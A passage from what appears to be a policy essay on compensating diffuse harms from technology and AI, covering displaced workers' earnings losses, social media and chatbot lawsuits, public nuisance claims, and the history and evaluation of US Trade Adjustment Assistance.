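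Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, combined records of workers' earnings with information about their firms. Long-serving workers who left struggling firms had long-term earnings losses averaging 25% a year. The losses began before the workers left, varied only slightly with age and sex, and were large even for those who found jobs in similar firms. A column by Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) puts the lasting losses found in later research at 15% to 25%.

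Most people who lose their jobs do better than these averages suggest. In *Adjusters and Casualties* (2025), the same four economists studied workers whose firms closed in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. They compared each worker with a weighted mix of up to 20 people of the same sex, education and occupation who had similar earnings beforehand and kept their jobs. The most common loss was about three months' pay over five years, and nearly a quarter of the workers earned more than their comparison group. The average loss was large because a small group had catastrophic losses. These workers were slow to change jobs at first, and later moved repeatedly without regaining their old pay.

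Losing a job to technology seems worse than losing it for other reasons. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) uses online job advertisements to measure how the skills required in each occupation changed, and attributes 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lack the skills required for new jobs in their old occupation move to one that still uses what they know but pays less.

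*Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study by Goldman Sachs economists that followed more than 20,000 Americans in two generations. Over ten years, the real earnings of people who lost jobs to technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as others displaced by technology. This is encouraging for today's graduates, but the study covers earlier technologies and leaves out people who were never hired.

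Some of these losses may still be transfers. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) finds that people who lost jobs in Washington State during the Great Recession earned less mainly because their hourly pay dropped and recovered slowly. Lower pay may only reflect a fall in the market price of a skill, which benefits customers. But workers may also be paid less because the knowledge they built up over twenty years in one firm is useless elsewhere, which is a loss to society as well as to them.

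Public help also needs a way to find the people who are worst hit. Athey, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, found in Swedish records that the largest losses fell on workers who were already vulnerable. They concluded that well-targeted help could be fairer and more efficient. Hanushek and colleagues were more doubtful, because workers' characteristics before the closure explained less than 20% of the variation in their losses. The two groups disagree partly about which characteristics to use. Athey, Simon and colleagues also found that losses varied as much within groups of similar age and schooling as between those groups, but they saw a role for targeting by industry and place.

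A displaced worker still has no one to sue, because a large loss is not in itself a legal wrong. A person who loses a quarter of their pay because a badly run firm collapses is as badly off as one who loses it to software.

### Who decides what is true

The argument about prices does not work for information. If unreliable machine-written pages crowd out good ones, readers are worse off directly, and their loss is not matched by lower prices for anyone else. When buyers cannot judge the quality of goods for themselves, Greenwald and Stiglitz treat average quality much as they treat pollution. In their simplest model of such a market, any small tax that raises average quality is beneficial.

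The argument against legal penalties for unreliable information is that they could lead to censorship. Mill opens chapter 2 of *On Liberty* by rejecting the idea that a government should decide for the people "what doctrines or what arguments they shall be allowed to hear". An official who can penalise unreliable pages can also penalise accurate ones that embarrass the government. Publishers afraid of making a mistake would remove more than the law required. Private bodies can act without ruling on anyone's rights, as Stack Overflow did when it banned answers written by ChatGPT.

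This is a good argument against letting officials or juries decide which general statements are too false to publish. It is weaker against measures that do not depend on whether a statement is true. A public body could count how many of the top search results are machine-written, or subsidise local reporting, although whoever hands out a subsidy may favour friendly newspapers. Mill accepted compulsory labels on poisons, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that they are dangerous. A label on machine-written text would work similarly, though American courts might object to forcing people to publish it. Stack Overflow could protect only its own site. These measures could help readers as a group, but none would give an individual reader a legal claim.

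### Other people's evenings

The case for leaving lost attention outside the law rests on respect for people's choices. Mill thought a person's voluntary choice was evidence that they found what they chose desirable, or at least endurable. He also thought that when an activity is only risky, others may warn a person but not stop them, since only that person can judge whether the risk is worth taking. Someone who spends an hour a night on videos may be tired and enjoying the rest. A court that awarded damages for that hour would have to decide that the person ought to have been doing something else.

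Mill made exceptions for children and for anyone too excited or absorbed to think clearly. He was discussing people in danger, but app designers also try to absorb their users. He wrote that alcohol sellers' interest in encouraging people to drink too much is "a real evil" that justifies restrictions on them. Yet he opposed a ban on alcohol, and he thought that closing beer houses merely to remove temptation treated workers like children.

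For apps, this argument supports public rules on design more than payments to users, since the restrictions on alcohol sellers did not compensate their customers. The case for damages is stronger when the users are children, or when a company has lied about what its product does, which falls under Mill's exception for fraud.

### The cost of deciding who lost what

Any lawsuit over a diffuse harm would also need to work out each person's loss. Hanushek and colleagues had German social security records covering whole careers, but they warned that their method was not suited to giving a reliable figure for any one worker and used the individual estimates only to study the overall distribution. A court that awarded everyone the average would overpay most people and badly underpay those with catastrophic losses. If it assessed each case separately, lawyers and expert witnesses could easily cost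 more than the typical loss of three months' pay.

A scheme that pays a fixed sum to anyone who meets simple conditions avoids most of this expense, as British redundancy payments do, but the sums will only roughly match people's losses. The objection is much weaker for a class action with a fixed award, because the court needs to examine the company's design only once.

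## The case for letting courts extend existing claims

In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on 25,000 advertisements without asking her. The majority found no precedent for a right to privacy and feared that creating such a right would lead to "litigation bordering upon the absurd". The state legislature outlawed such advertisements the next year, Georgia's highest court recognised a right to privacy in 1905, and most other states eventually followed.

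People who want courts to hear claims over diffuse harm can point to histories like this one. The use of Roberson's face was not a legal injury in 1902, just as an hour lost to an app is not one today. They can build on three kinds of claim: statutes that set damages for a small intrusion, negligence suits over the design of a product, and suits that a government brings on behalf of the public.

### Five hundred dollars for one call

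Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991 after finding that people regarded automated calls as a nuisance and an invasion of privacy. The Act allows damages of $500 for each unlawful call, and up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Federal judges still had to decide whether one call or text was a concrete injury, and at first they disagreed.

In *Salcedo v. Hanna* (2019), a man sued his former lawyer over a single text offering a discount. A federal appeal court in Atlanta ruled that he had no standing, comparing the text to a flyer briefly waved in your face on a busy pavement. The next year, an appeal court in Chicago considered *Gadelhak v. AT&T*, in which a man sued over five survey texts from the phone company, though he was not a customer. Judge Amy Coney Barrett, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that a few texts might be too minor to win a traditional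 privacy claim, but that they caused the same kind of harm as intrusions that courts had long let people sue over. Congress, she wrote, could decide that a smaller amount of that harm was enough for a claim.

The Atlanta court adopted this view in *Drazen v. Pinto* (2023), which concerned a settlement between the internet company GoDaddy and about 1.26 million people, some of whom had received only one text. The full court overruled *Salcedo*. It held that the harm must be similar in kind to a traditional one, but that Congress decides how severe it must be. The traditional harm in this case was intrusion on privacy, which American courts had accepted only in the twentieth century.

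The Act is an exception to a pattern that the legal scholar Tim Wu describes in *Blind Spot* (2019). Wu argues that attention is a scarce resource that companies such as Google and Facebook collect and resell to advertisers. Competition and consumer protection agencies look for harm mainly in prices, so they struggle when a product is free, and they have no good way to deal with companies that seize attention without consent. For example, a gas pump screen may start playing advertisements while the driver is holding the nozzle.

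The argument applies less well to apps, because users agree to the exchange and get something for it. For free services, Wu suggests that regulators treat more advertising for the same service as a price rise. That would help an agency assess a merger, but it would not give users a legal claim.

Consent makes an automated call lawful, and the person who gave it can withdraw it. A legislature could give a time limit that a user sets in an app the same force as withdrawing consent to calls. A company that kept playing videos after the limit would be in much the same position as a caller who kept calling after consent was withdrawn, and its own records would show each breach. Legislators have so far been more cautious. For example, California's 2024 law against addictive feeds for children leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

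Fixed awards also worry judges when they add up. A jury found that ViSalus, which sold weight-loss products, had made 1,850,440 unlawful calls, and at $500 each the total came to $925 million. In 2022 a federal appeal court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether so large a sum violated the company's right to due process. An app with ten million users could incur liability on that scale in one evening.

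### The social media trials

No statute gives app users a fixed sum, so young people suing social media companies have relied mainly on negligence. The first of their cases to reach a verdict ended in Los Angeles in March 2026. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as Kaley, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury found that negligence by YouTube and by Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended $3 million more as punishment. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

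Section 230 bars most claims over what users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, which can keep a child watching regardless of what the videos show. In the federal lawsuits in Oakland, however, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and the lack of default limits on session length, though she allowed claims over weak age checks and parental controls. The barred claims included those closest to attention capture.

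To decide causation, a California jury asks whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. The conduct need not be the only cause, so Kaley did not have to rule out every other source of her distress. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) quotes Meta's reply that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, after the trial judge refused them a new trial. The jury's verdict sets no precedent for the thousands of similar suits, though it gives both sides an idea of what a claim might be worth.

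The next Los Angeles trial produced no verdict. Two teenagers alleged that addictive design had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported that Meta settled with one of them during jury selection. Snap settled with both three days later, on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

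The cases are also hard to combine. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reported that when a lawyer asked the Los Angeles judge to try two of them together, Meta's lawyer objected that they were "fundamentally different cases". The objection serves Meta's interests but has some merit. Each claimant has her own medical history and a feed the software selected for her, so a court cannot decide causation once for everyone. A statute with a fixed award avoids this problem because claimants don't have to prove what the call did to them.

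### Chatbots

Companies that make chatbots can also argue that the software's words are speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app, in 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with one of the app's characters. Her claims included defective design, negligence and deceptive trade practices. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had hired them and licensed the technology. The company asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment.

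In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in a federal court in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She found that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She also treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. The judges in the mushroom case used a similar distinction to protect a publisher, but here it allowed a claim over matters such as the app's failure to confirm users' ages. Someone whom a chatbot had merely misinformed would probably still lose under this distinction.

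Conway decided only that the case could continue. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle it along with several other families' suits, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning. Similar claims are pending against other companies. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more suits followed that November, some on behalf of adults.

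Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities", in a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

The bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims become unsecured creditors, who share what is left after secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid. Law360 reported that the company planned to auction its assets, starting with a $20 million bid from Disney. That bid is well below the company's debts, and the buyer in such a sale normally takes the business free of earlier claims. Insurance may cover some of the loss. The halt does not normally protect other defendants, so a family that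 also has a claim against Google may find that claim more useful.

Governments keep more power than families do because bankruptcy's halt on legal action does not cover most regulatory enforcement, although a state can't use that exception to collect a money judgment. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice in which dozens of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address the product's safety and privacy problems.

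### Suing on behalf of everyone

When the whole public shares a loss, an individual's claim usually fails, but a public nuisance claim depends on the harm being shared. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public holds in common, such as the use of a road or a clean river. A state or city can sue to have it stopped and cleaned up.

Supporters of wider claims often cite the tobacco lawsuits. For forty years smokers sued cigarette companies and won almost nothing, partly because jurors thought that people who chose to smoke had accepted the risk. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued instead for what the state had spent on treating sick smokers, on grounds that included public nuisance. The companies could not easily argue that a state had accepted the risk of smoking. Other states followed. Mississippi and three others settled first, and in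 1998 the companies agreed to pay the remaining 46 about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on advertising. But the states got this money through settlements rather than court rulings, and a federal judge in Texas had thrown out that state's nuisance claim in 1997. The money also went to state governments, which were free to spend it on things unrelated to smoking.

Oklahoma used the same theory to sue over opioid painkillers. In 2019 a trial judge ordered the drug maker Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards the cost of the state's addiction crisis. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the order in 2021, for reasons that would apply to many other products. It held that selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, even if the product injures many individuals. It also reasoned that a manufacturer cannot clean up a nuisance caused by goods it no longer controls,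 and could remain liable for ever. The court thought that nuisance law was for "discrete, localized problems, not policy problems", which it left to legislators. Ohio's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against pharmacy chains in 2024 because a state statute on defective products had replaced such claims. Opioid suits across the country have still produced settlements worth more than $50 billion, since few companies wanted to risk rulings by other courts.

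New Mexico has now won a nuisance case over social media. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that the design of Facebook and Instagram had also created a public nuisance. He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to their pollution, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The comparison meets one of the Oklahoma court's objections, because Meta still runs its platforms and can change them, whereas a drug maker can't alter a pill it has sold.

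Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) lists $420 million for treatment, $90 million for screening, $33 million for prevention and awareness, and smaller sums for referrals and oversight. New Mexico law generally does not allow damages for this type of nuisance, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP explains, so the order resembles an environmental clean-up order. A teenager who needs treatment therefore doesn't have to prove that Instagram made her ill.

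The judge was more cautious about the design itself. He limited under-18s to 90 hours a month but did not restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or recommendation algorithms, because rival companies use them too and an order against Meta alone would put it at a disadvantage. The restrictions apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal. The $942 million total is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

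Dozens of states acting together obtained larger sums, mainly under consumer protection and children's privacy laws. Meta settled with 48 states on 26 August, in the second week of a trial in Oakland. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) puts the settlement at up to $18 billion, with new safeguards for children. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms too weak.

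About 1,200 school districts are also suing for what they have spent on pupils' mental health. The first case due for trial, from Breathitt County in rural Kentucky, ended in settlements with all four companies, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). Claims Journal's *Meta Settles School Suit Over Social Media, Averting First Trial* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the companies' theoretical liability to school districts at almost $400 billion. That is over $300 million per district, so it is a poor guide to what the companies will pay.

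### What the extreme cases leave out

These cases show that courts can quickly extend old claims to new products. But most of the people whose claims went forward were children when the harm began, and the claims either alleged a recognised condition, such as depression or an eating disorder, or concerned a child's death. It is harder to argue that a child consented, and a diagnosis supplies a type of damage that negligence law already accepts. Adults who lost only time have neither advantage.

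Even the New Mexico judgment does not treat lost time as the injury. Biedscheid found that Meta had deliberately used endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications to keep users on its platforms for longer, but he counted this as a cause of depression, self-harm and pressure on public services. A teenager could lose half an hour a day, or about 15 hours a month, to videos she did not mean to watch without ever reaching his limit of 90 hours a month.

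*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes suicides as only the most visible part of a wider range of possible harms from chatbots that act as friends or partners. One trait it examines is that these relationships have no natural end. Users of the companion app Replika have reported guilt at the thought of abandoning their companion by deleting their account. The paper lists reduced autonomy and lost time and attention among the possible results, but presents most of these links as hypotheses for others to test. People are unlikely to find a lawyer for a harm such as staying up late because a chatbot seems sad when they leave.

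Companies may respond to such lawsuits by protecting the users most likely to sue. They can check ages, detect talk of self-harm and restrict children's accounts, which are all worth doing, but leave the product largely unchanged for adults. Settlements spare families the strain of a trial, but a settlement on undisclosed terms leaves the public without a finding about what the product did.

### Lost jobs and unreliable information

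A statute modelled on the phone-call law could reach some displaced workers, because a legislature can create the legal wrong that their claims lack. It might extend the WARN Act's notice requirement to smaller layoffs caused by software, and award a fixed sum to each worker who gets no warning. As under that Act, an employer that gave notice would owe nothing for the lost job. People who would have applied for jobs that no longer exist would gain nothing, since no one can identify them. Design claims offer workers even less, because the software that replaces them works as its buyer intended.

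A public nuisance suit over jobs would be hard to win, even though a state could claim what it spends on unemployment benefits, much as Mississippi claimed the cost of treating smokers. States accused the tobacco companies of lying about their products, and New Mexico accused Meta of misleading parents about children's safety, but a company that openly sells a cheaper way to do the work has deceived nobody. Courts also do not recognise a public right to have employers keep hiring.

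Information is a better fit for nuisance law, because a fall in its quality affects something the public shares. A state would not need to find a particular victim, and a clean-up fund could pay for local reporting or better ways to check sources without anyone having to work out each reader's loss. Nuisance law can also hold one polluter responsible when others have contributed.

The obstacles are still large. A judge would have to decide which pages count as pollution, and the First Amendment protects even many false statements. Thousands of people publish machine-written pages, so the natural defendant would be a company whose model wrote a large share of them, and that company would blame the publishers. Judges who think drug sales are too broad a problem for nuisance law would probably think the same of the state of public knowledge. A state's best chance would be against a company that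 had knowingly deceived the public about its product, but such deception is a small part of the problem.

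## The case for adjustment assistance

Adjustment assistance gives public income support, retraining or wage top-ups to people who lose work to a named economic change, even if they have no one to sue. Its supporters do not have to show that anyone did wrong, because their argument rests on the gain from the change. In the translation example, the buyers gained enough to compensate the translators in full and still be $30,000 better off. Supporters think that a society that accepts a change for the sake of such a gain ought to compensate the people who lose from it.

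The proposal avoids the main objection to lawsuits, since the seller owes nothing and has no reason to raise the price. But someone still has to decide who lost out because of the change, and the assistance has to help them. The United States tried to do both for sixty years for workers who lost their jobs to imports.

### A bargain over tariffs

In 1954 David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers union, proposed that the government help workers who lost their jobs to trade. The commission on foreign economic policy on which he sat rejected the idea by 16 votes to 1, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). John F. Kennedy, then a first-term senator, soon introduced a similar bill. His promise of such a programme during his 1960 presidential campaign helped him win the endorsement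 of the main union federation. In 1962, when he asked Congress for power to cut tariffs, he said that people hurt by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) that year.

The government had reason to help these workers because it was lowering the tariffs itself, knew that some factories would close, and needed the unions' support. These reasons don't apply to AI in the same way. A company can sell a chatbot without asking Congress or the people whose work the chatbot will do, so those people have less to bargain with.

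The remaining argument, the general one from shared gains, may justify compensating too many losses. The Gloucester schoolmasters also lost income to a change that benefited the public, and few people think the town owed them compensation. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's answer is that adjustment programmes are usually meant for losses that are significant, persistent and concentrated in an identifiable group. Long-serving workers who permanently lose a quarter of their pay meet the first two conditions. It is still uncertain whether losses from AI will be concentrated in particular places or occupations.

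### What the workers had to prove

The 1962 Act set a demanding test. Workers had to show that a trade agreement had increased imports, and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. Suppose a shoe factory with thirty-year-old machines closes after its foreign rivals double their sales and its main customer goes bankrupt. The workers would have to show that imports mattered more than the old machines and the bankruptcy, and that the imports came from a tariff cut and not simply from lower wages abroad.

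Successful applicants could receive up to 75% of their old wage, including unemployment insurance, for a year, and for a further 26 weeks if they were in training. Workers and their unions filed 26 applications, but nobody received this help for more than six years, because the tariff commission that judged the applications approved none until November 1969. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth blames the wording of the Act, which Congress had tightened during negotiations; the commission's even stricter reading of it; and apparent neglect by the Kennedy and Johnson administrations.

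The Trade Act of 1974 loosened the test. Workers no longer had to connect the imports to a trade agreement, and the imports only had to have "contributed importantly" to the job losses. The Act explained that a cause could be important without being more important than any other. The shoe workers could now qualify despite the old machines. A petition went through four steps:

1. A group of workers, or their union, asked the US Department of Labor to certify everyone affected at a workplace. In later versions of the programme, employers and state officials could also file.
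2. An investigator checked whether jobs and sales had fallen and competing imports had risen. The figures came from the employer, and often from its customers, whom the investigator asked whether they had switched to foreign suppliers.
3. The department decided whether imports had contributed importantly. The 1974 Act gave it 60 days.
4. If the answer was yes, each worker in the group could apply for benefits locally, subject to conditions such as the date of the layoff.

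Workers seeking adjustment assistance had to prove much less than a negligence claimant does. One finding about cause covered the whole workplace, so no worker had to show that their own job would have survived without the imports. Employers had little reason to fight a petition, since taxpayers paid for the assistance. But the investigator still had to separate the effect of imports from every other reason a business might shrink.

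### From 81% to under 15%

The government certified 1.3 million workers for adjustment assistance between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980 alone. It approved about 65% of petitions in the late 1970s and 81% in 1980. After Ronald Reagan became president, Congress cut the allowances at his request, his administration judged claims more strictly, and the approval rate for 1981 and 1982 was below 15%. Applications also fell sharply, and one expert suspected that many workers thought the programme no longer existed.

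Foreign competition cannot have changed that much in a year. Some of the new petitions may have been weaker, but most of the fall probably came from officials applying the test more strictly. "Importantly" has no obvious cutoff, so an administration that disliked the programme could shrink it without repealing it.

Later presidents and Congresses expanded the programme again, usually in exchange for votes on trade. In the 1990s it began to cover workers whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada. A 2002 law added a tax credit for health insurance and covered workers who made parts for products facing import competition. In 2009 Congress made the largest expansion since the 1970s, admitting service workers for the first time and extending allowances to as much as two and a half years for people in training. About 280,000 workers were certified in the 2010 fiscal year, the most since 1980,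 though the recession also contributed.

Congress never made the programme permanent. The last full authorisation expired in June 2021, and a more limited version ran for another year. The Department of Labor stopped investigating new petitions on 1 July 2022, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Funding fell from $790 million in 2017 to $29 million in 2024. Workers certified before then keep a lifetime right to training. The department cites 1,200 people who lost their jobs when a U.S. Steel plant closed in 2016 and can still request it. States therefore have to keep offices ready for applicants who may never come. The Trump administration wants to end the programme.

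### Did the help work?

A programme's effect is hard to measure because the people who enter it differ from those who don't. A laid-off machinist with a good job offer will take it, while a colleague who expects a long search may sign up for two years of training. Comparing the two will make the training look bad even if it helped. If the most determined workers train instead, the comparison will make the training look better than it is.

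Early evaluations were discouraging. The research organisation Mathematica compared people who began receiving assistance in 1976 with laid-off workers who had only unemployment insurance, and concluded that the services had done little to reduce recipients' losses. Its next study, of workers from the late 1980s, found that the programme reached the right people but that training did not substantially raise their earnings in the first three years. Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci (2011) found no statistical evidence that the programme improved employment overall, but they found that training raised the chance of having a job by 10 to 12 percentage points.

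The most cited evaluation is one that the Department of Labor commissioned from Mathematica and published in 2012. It followed participants for four years and compared them with unemployed workers who had not taken part. By the end the participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, and on some measures they were slightly ahead. But they had earned little while they were training, and their benefits did not make up the difference. After adding what the government had spent, the researchers put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. (They left out any benefit from making free trade easier to pass.)

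The economist Benjamin Hyman (2018) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a different comparison. Some of the department's investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry, and petitions were assigned to investigators almost at random. Hyman used 20 years of US Census Bureau data to compare workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with similar workers whose petitions went to strict ones. Workers who retrained through the programme gave up about $10,000 in income while training but earned about $50,000 more over ten years, and they were more likely to move to a new industry or a better labour market. The gains faded over time only in states where training was short.

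Several differences could explain the disagreement:

- **Who was compared.** Mathematica chose comparison workers who looked similar on paper, but acknowledged that participants might have differed in ways it could not observe. If they had worse prospects from the start, the programme would look worse than it was.
- **When.** Mathematica's participants were looking for work during the Great Recession, when even a well-trained worker might have found nothing. Hyman's data cover good years as well as bad.
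- **How long.** Training costs come first and the benefits come later, so four years may be too short. This probably isn't enough to explain the gap, however. To cancel a loss of $53,802 over ten more years, a participant would have to do better than the comparison group by about $5,400 a year, which is more than "slightly ahead" suggests.
- **Whose petitions.** Hyman's method measures the effect on workers whose approval depended on the investigator. It cannot reveal what happened to workers with such strong cases that anyone would have approved them.

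Hyman's study is better evidence that the assistance itself raised earnings, because which investigator happened to handle a petition should be unrelated to a worker's prospects. His result does not show that every participant gained, and a programme with poor or very short courses might do much less. But his method worked only because investigators decided similar petitions differently. That inconsistency is a weakness of the causal test, because some workers missed out on about $50,000 by being assigned a strict investigator.

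### Paying people to take a worse job

Unlike training, which keeps people out of work for a time, wage insurance rewards them for going back. The TAA version was for workers aged 50 or over whose new jobs paid less than their old ones. The government covered half of the gap for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. A worker who went from $45,000 a year to $37,000 would receive $4,000 a year.

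Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared workers who lost their jobs just above the minimum age of 50 with workers who lost theirs just below it. The two groups are much alike except that only the older one can claim, so any difference in how they fare probably comes from the insurance. Eligible workers were 8% to 17% more likely to have a job in the two years after losing their old one, but this effect later disappeared. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more. The economists calculated that the scheme returned more money to the government than it cost.

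This scheme is about as close as any government has come to the insurance that Lee and Zeckhauser found missing from the market. Officials don't have to estimate each person's loss, because the payment depends on two wages they can check. But the study's evidence is strongest for people near 50, and a 30-year-old might respond differently. The scheme also does little for the small group of workers with catastrophic losses. Someone who finds no new job gets nothing. Someone whose pay falls from $50,000 to $37,500, the 25% loss that Jacobson and colleagues found, would reach the $10,000 limit in about 19 months and could then lose $12,500 a year for the rest of their career.

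### The people it missed

An assistance programme can help everyone who enters it but still reach only a minority of the people it is meant for. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. The three-year total of about 390,000 people covered is about a fifth of the upper estimate of jobs lost.

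The fraction is rough, because the jobs disappeared over more than three years and the programme also covered people who lost work to imports from other countries. Even if the losses were spread evenly over ten years, though, they would come to 200,000 a year, so training would have reached at most a quarter of the workers.

The programme's design explains much of the shortfall. Someone had to know the programme existed and file a petition, and the unions that filed many of the petitions represented a shrinking share of workers. Service workers could not qualify until 2009. Even successful applicants often waited months or years between losing their jobs and getting help, although the Department of Labor has found that people do better the sooner they start training. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth argues that officials put more effort into excluding ineligible workers than into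 enrolling eligible ones.

Opponents had reason to worry about the first kind of mistake. If officials certify a factory that would have closed anyway, its workers get more from taxpayers than equally unlucky people elsewhere. In 1973 President Nixon proposed to phase out the programme and offer better unemployment benefits to everyone. But the programme reached so few workers that refusing people who qualified was probably the larger mistake.

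It did even less for the places where they lived. A fund for counties hurt by the North American Free Trade Agreement received less than $45 million and took over three years to start paying out. Congress created a broader scheme for communities in 2009 but repealed it by 2012.

### "Burial insurance"

By the 1970s many union members called the programme "burial insurance", because it paid out only after the job was gone. Their federation, the AFL-CIO, opposed it for a time, but Richard Trumka, its president from 2009 to 2021, made a larger TAA a condition of supporting new trade deals.

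The phrase contains two complaints. The first is that the help was meagre and came late, which more money and quicker decisions could fix. The second is that the programme made it easier for politicians to let the jobs go. More generous help would not fix this, because it would give them a better excuse. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth notes that politicians used TAA as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some of the losses. It also argues that even a better programme would not have justified the government's failure to activate special safeguards when Chinese imports surged in the early 2000s.

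Studies of voting give some support to the politicians' side of the bargain. Yotam Margalit (2011) found that job losses from foreign competition cost the president's party more votes in 2004 than other job losses did, and that the effect was larger where the government had refused more applications for assistance. He found that officials refusing more applications in Democratic areas did not explain the result. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc (2021) found, in 25 years of data, that counties with more successful petitions for assistance were less likely to ask for tariff protection later, while rejected petitions had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You (2021) found that Donald Trump received a slightly smaller share of the vote in 2016 in counties with higher approval rates for petitions.

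All three studies compare places, so they cannot show whether individual voters felt differently after receiving a cheque. Counties where petitions succeeded may also have had better-organised workers. In all three, though, approval mattered, which suggests that a programme that refuses most applicants earns little goodwill.

Some workers preferred to bargain for help themselves. During a wave of automation in the 1960s, unions and employers set up "automation funds", which managers, workers' representatives and outside experts ran jointly. The fund at the meatpacking company Armour struggled at first, then found a better combination of retraining and help with moving. These funds softened the losses but did not prevent them. They are the closest precedent for AI in one respect, because they dealt with job losses from machines rather than imports. However, they depended on strong unions,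 which most office workers today do not have.

### Proposals for AI

The idea of covering automation predates ChatGPT. Before TAA lapsed, Senator Gary Peters proposed extending it to workers who lose their jobs to machines, according to Andrew Dunn, a law student at Harvard. Dunn suggests that states automatically enrol workers in similar benefits when they receive a WARN notice. Workers would then not have to petition and wait, but the plan would leave out anyone in a layoff too small to require the federal notice, such as the thirty-five people the insurer replaced with a chatbot.

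Most of the activity in Congress concerns whether to study such a programme. In December 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) with bipartisan support. It would direct the Department of Labor to study the design of a Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. The bill would also require employers to state in a WARN notice whether AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, and to estimate the percentage of the job losses AI caused.

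Banks and Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, argued for the bill on 29 July 2026 at a hearing of a Senate subcommittee that Banks chairs. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reported that the expert witnesses mostly played down the risk of mass unemployment. Liya Palagashvili, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, said the data on young workers in the most exposed fields fitted "slower hiring" better than layoffs. If that is right, a copy of TAA would miss many of the people affected, because TAA's eligibility test began with a group of workers who had lost their jobs or were about to.

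A draft in the other chamber takes up this problem. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* contains a similar study, which would consider help for "job-seekers impacted by artificial intelligence" as well as for dismissed workers. The Department of Labor would have to draw on the lessons of TAA and propose answers to questions such as these:

- What evidence should be enough to show that AI affected a worker, and what data would provide it?
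- Should workers have to petition at all and, if so, as individuals or in groups?
- Could officials give preliminary approval and check the details later?
- Could the department use AI to help decide the petitions?
- Would retraining credits or some other kind of help work best, and could pilot schemes with random assignment find out?

Random assignment would remove the doubts about comparison groups in evaluations of TAA. The draft would allow $1 million for the study. A separate report on policy options would have to assess unemployment insurance and could also cover wage insurance.

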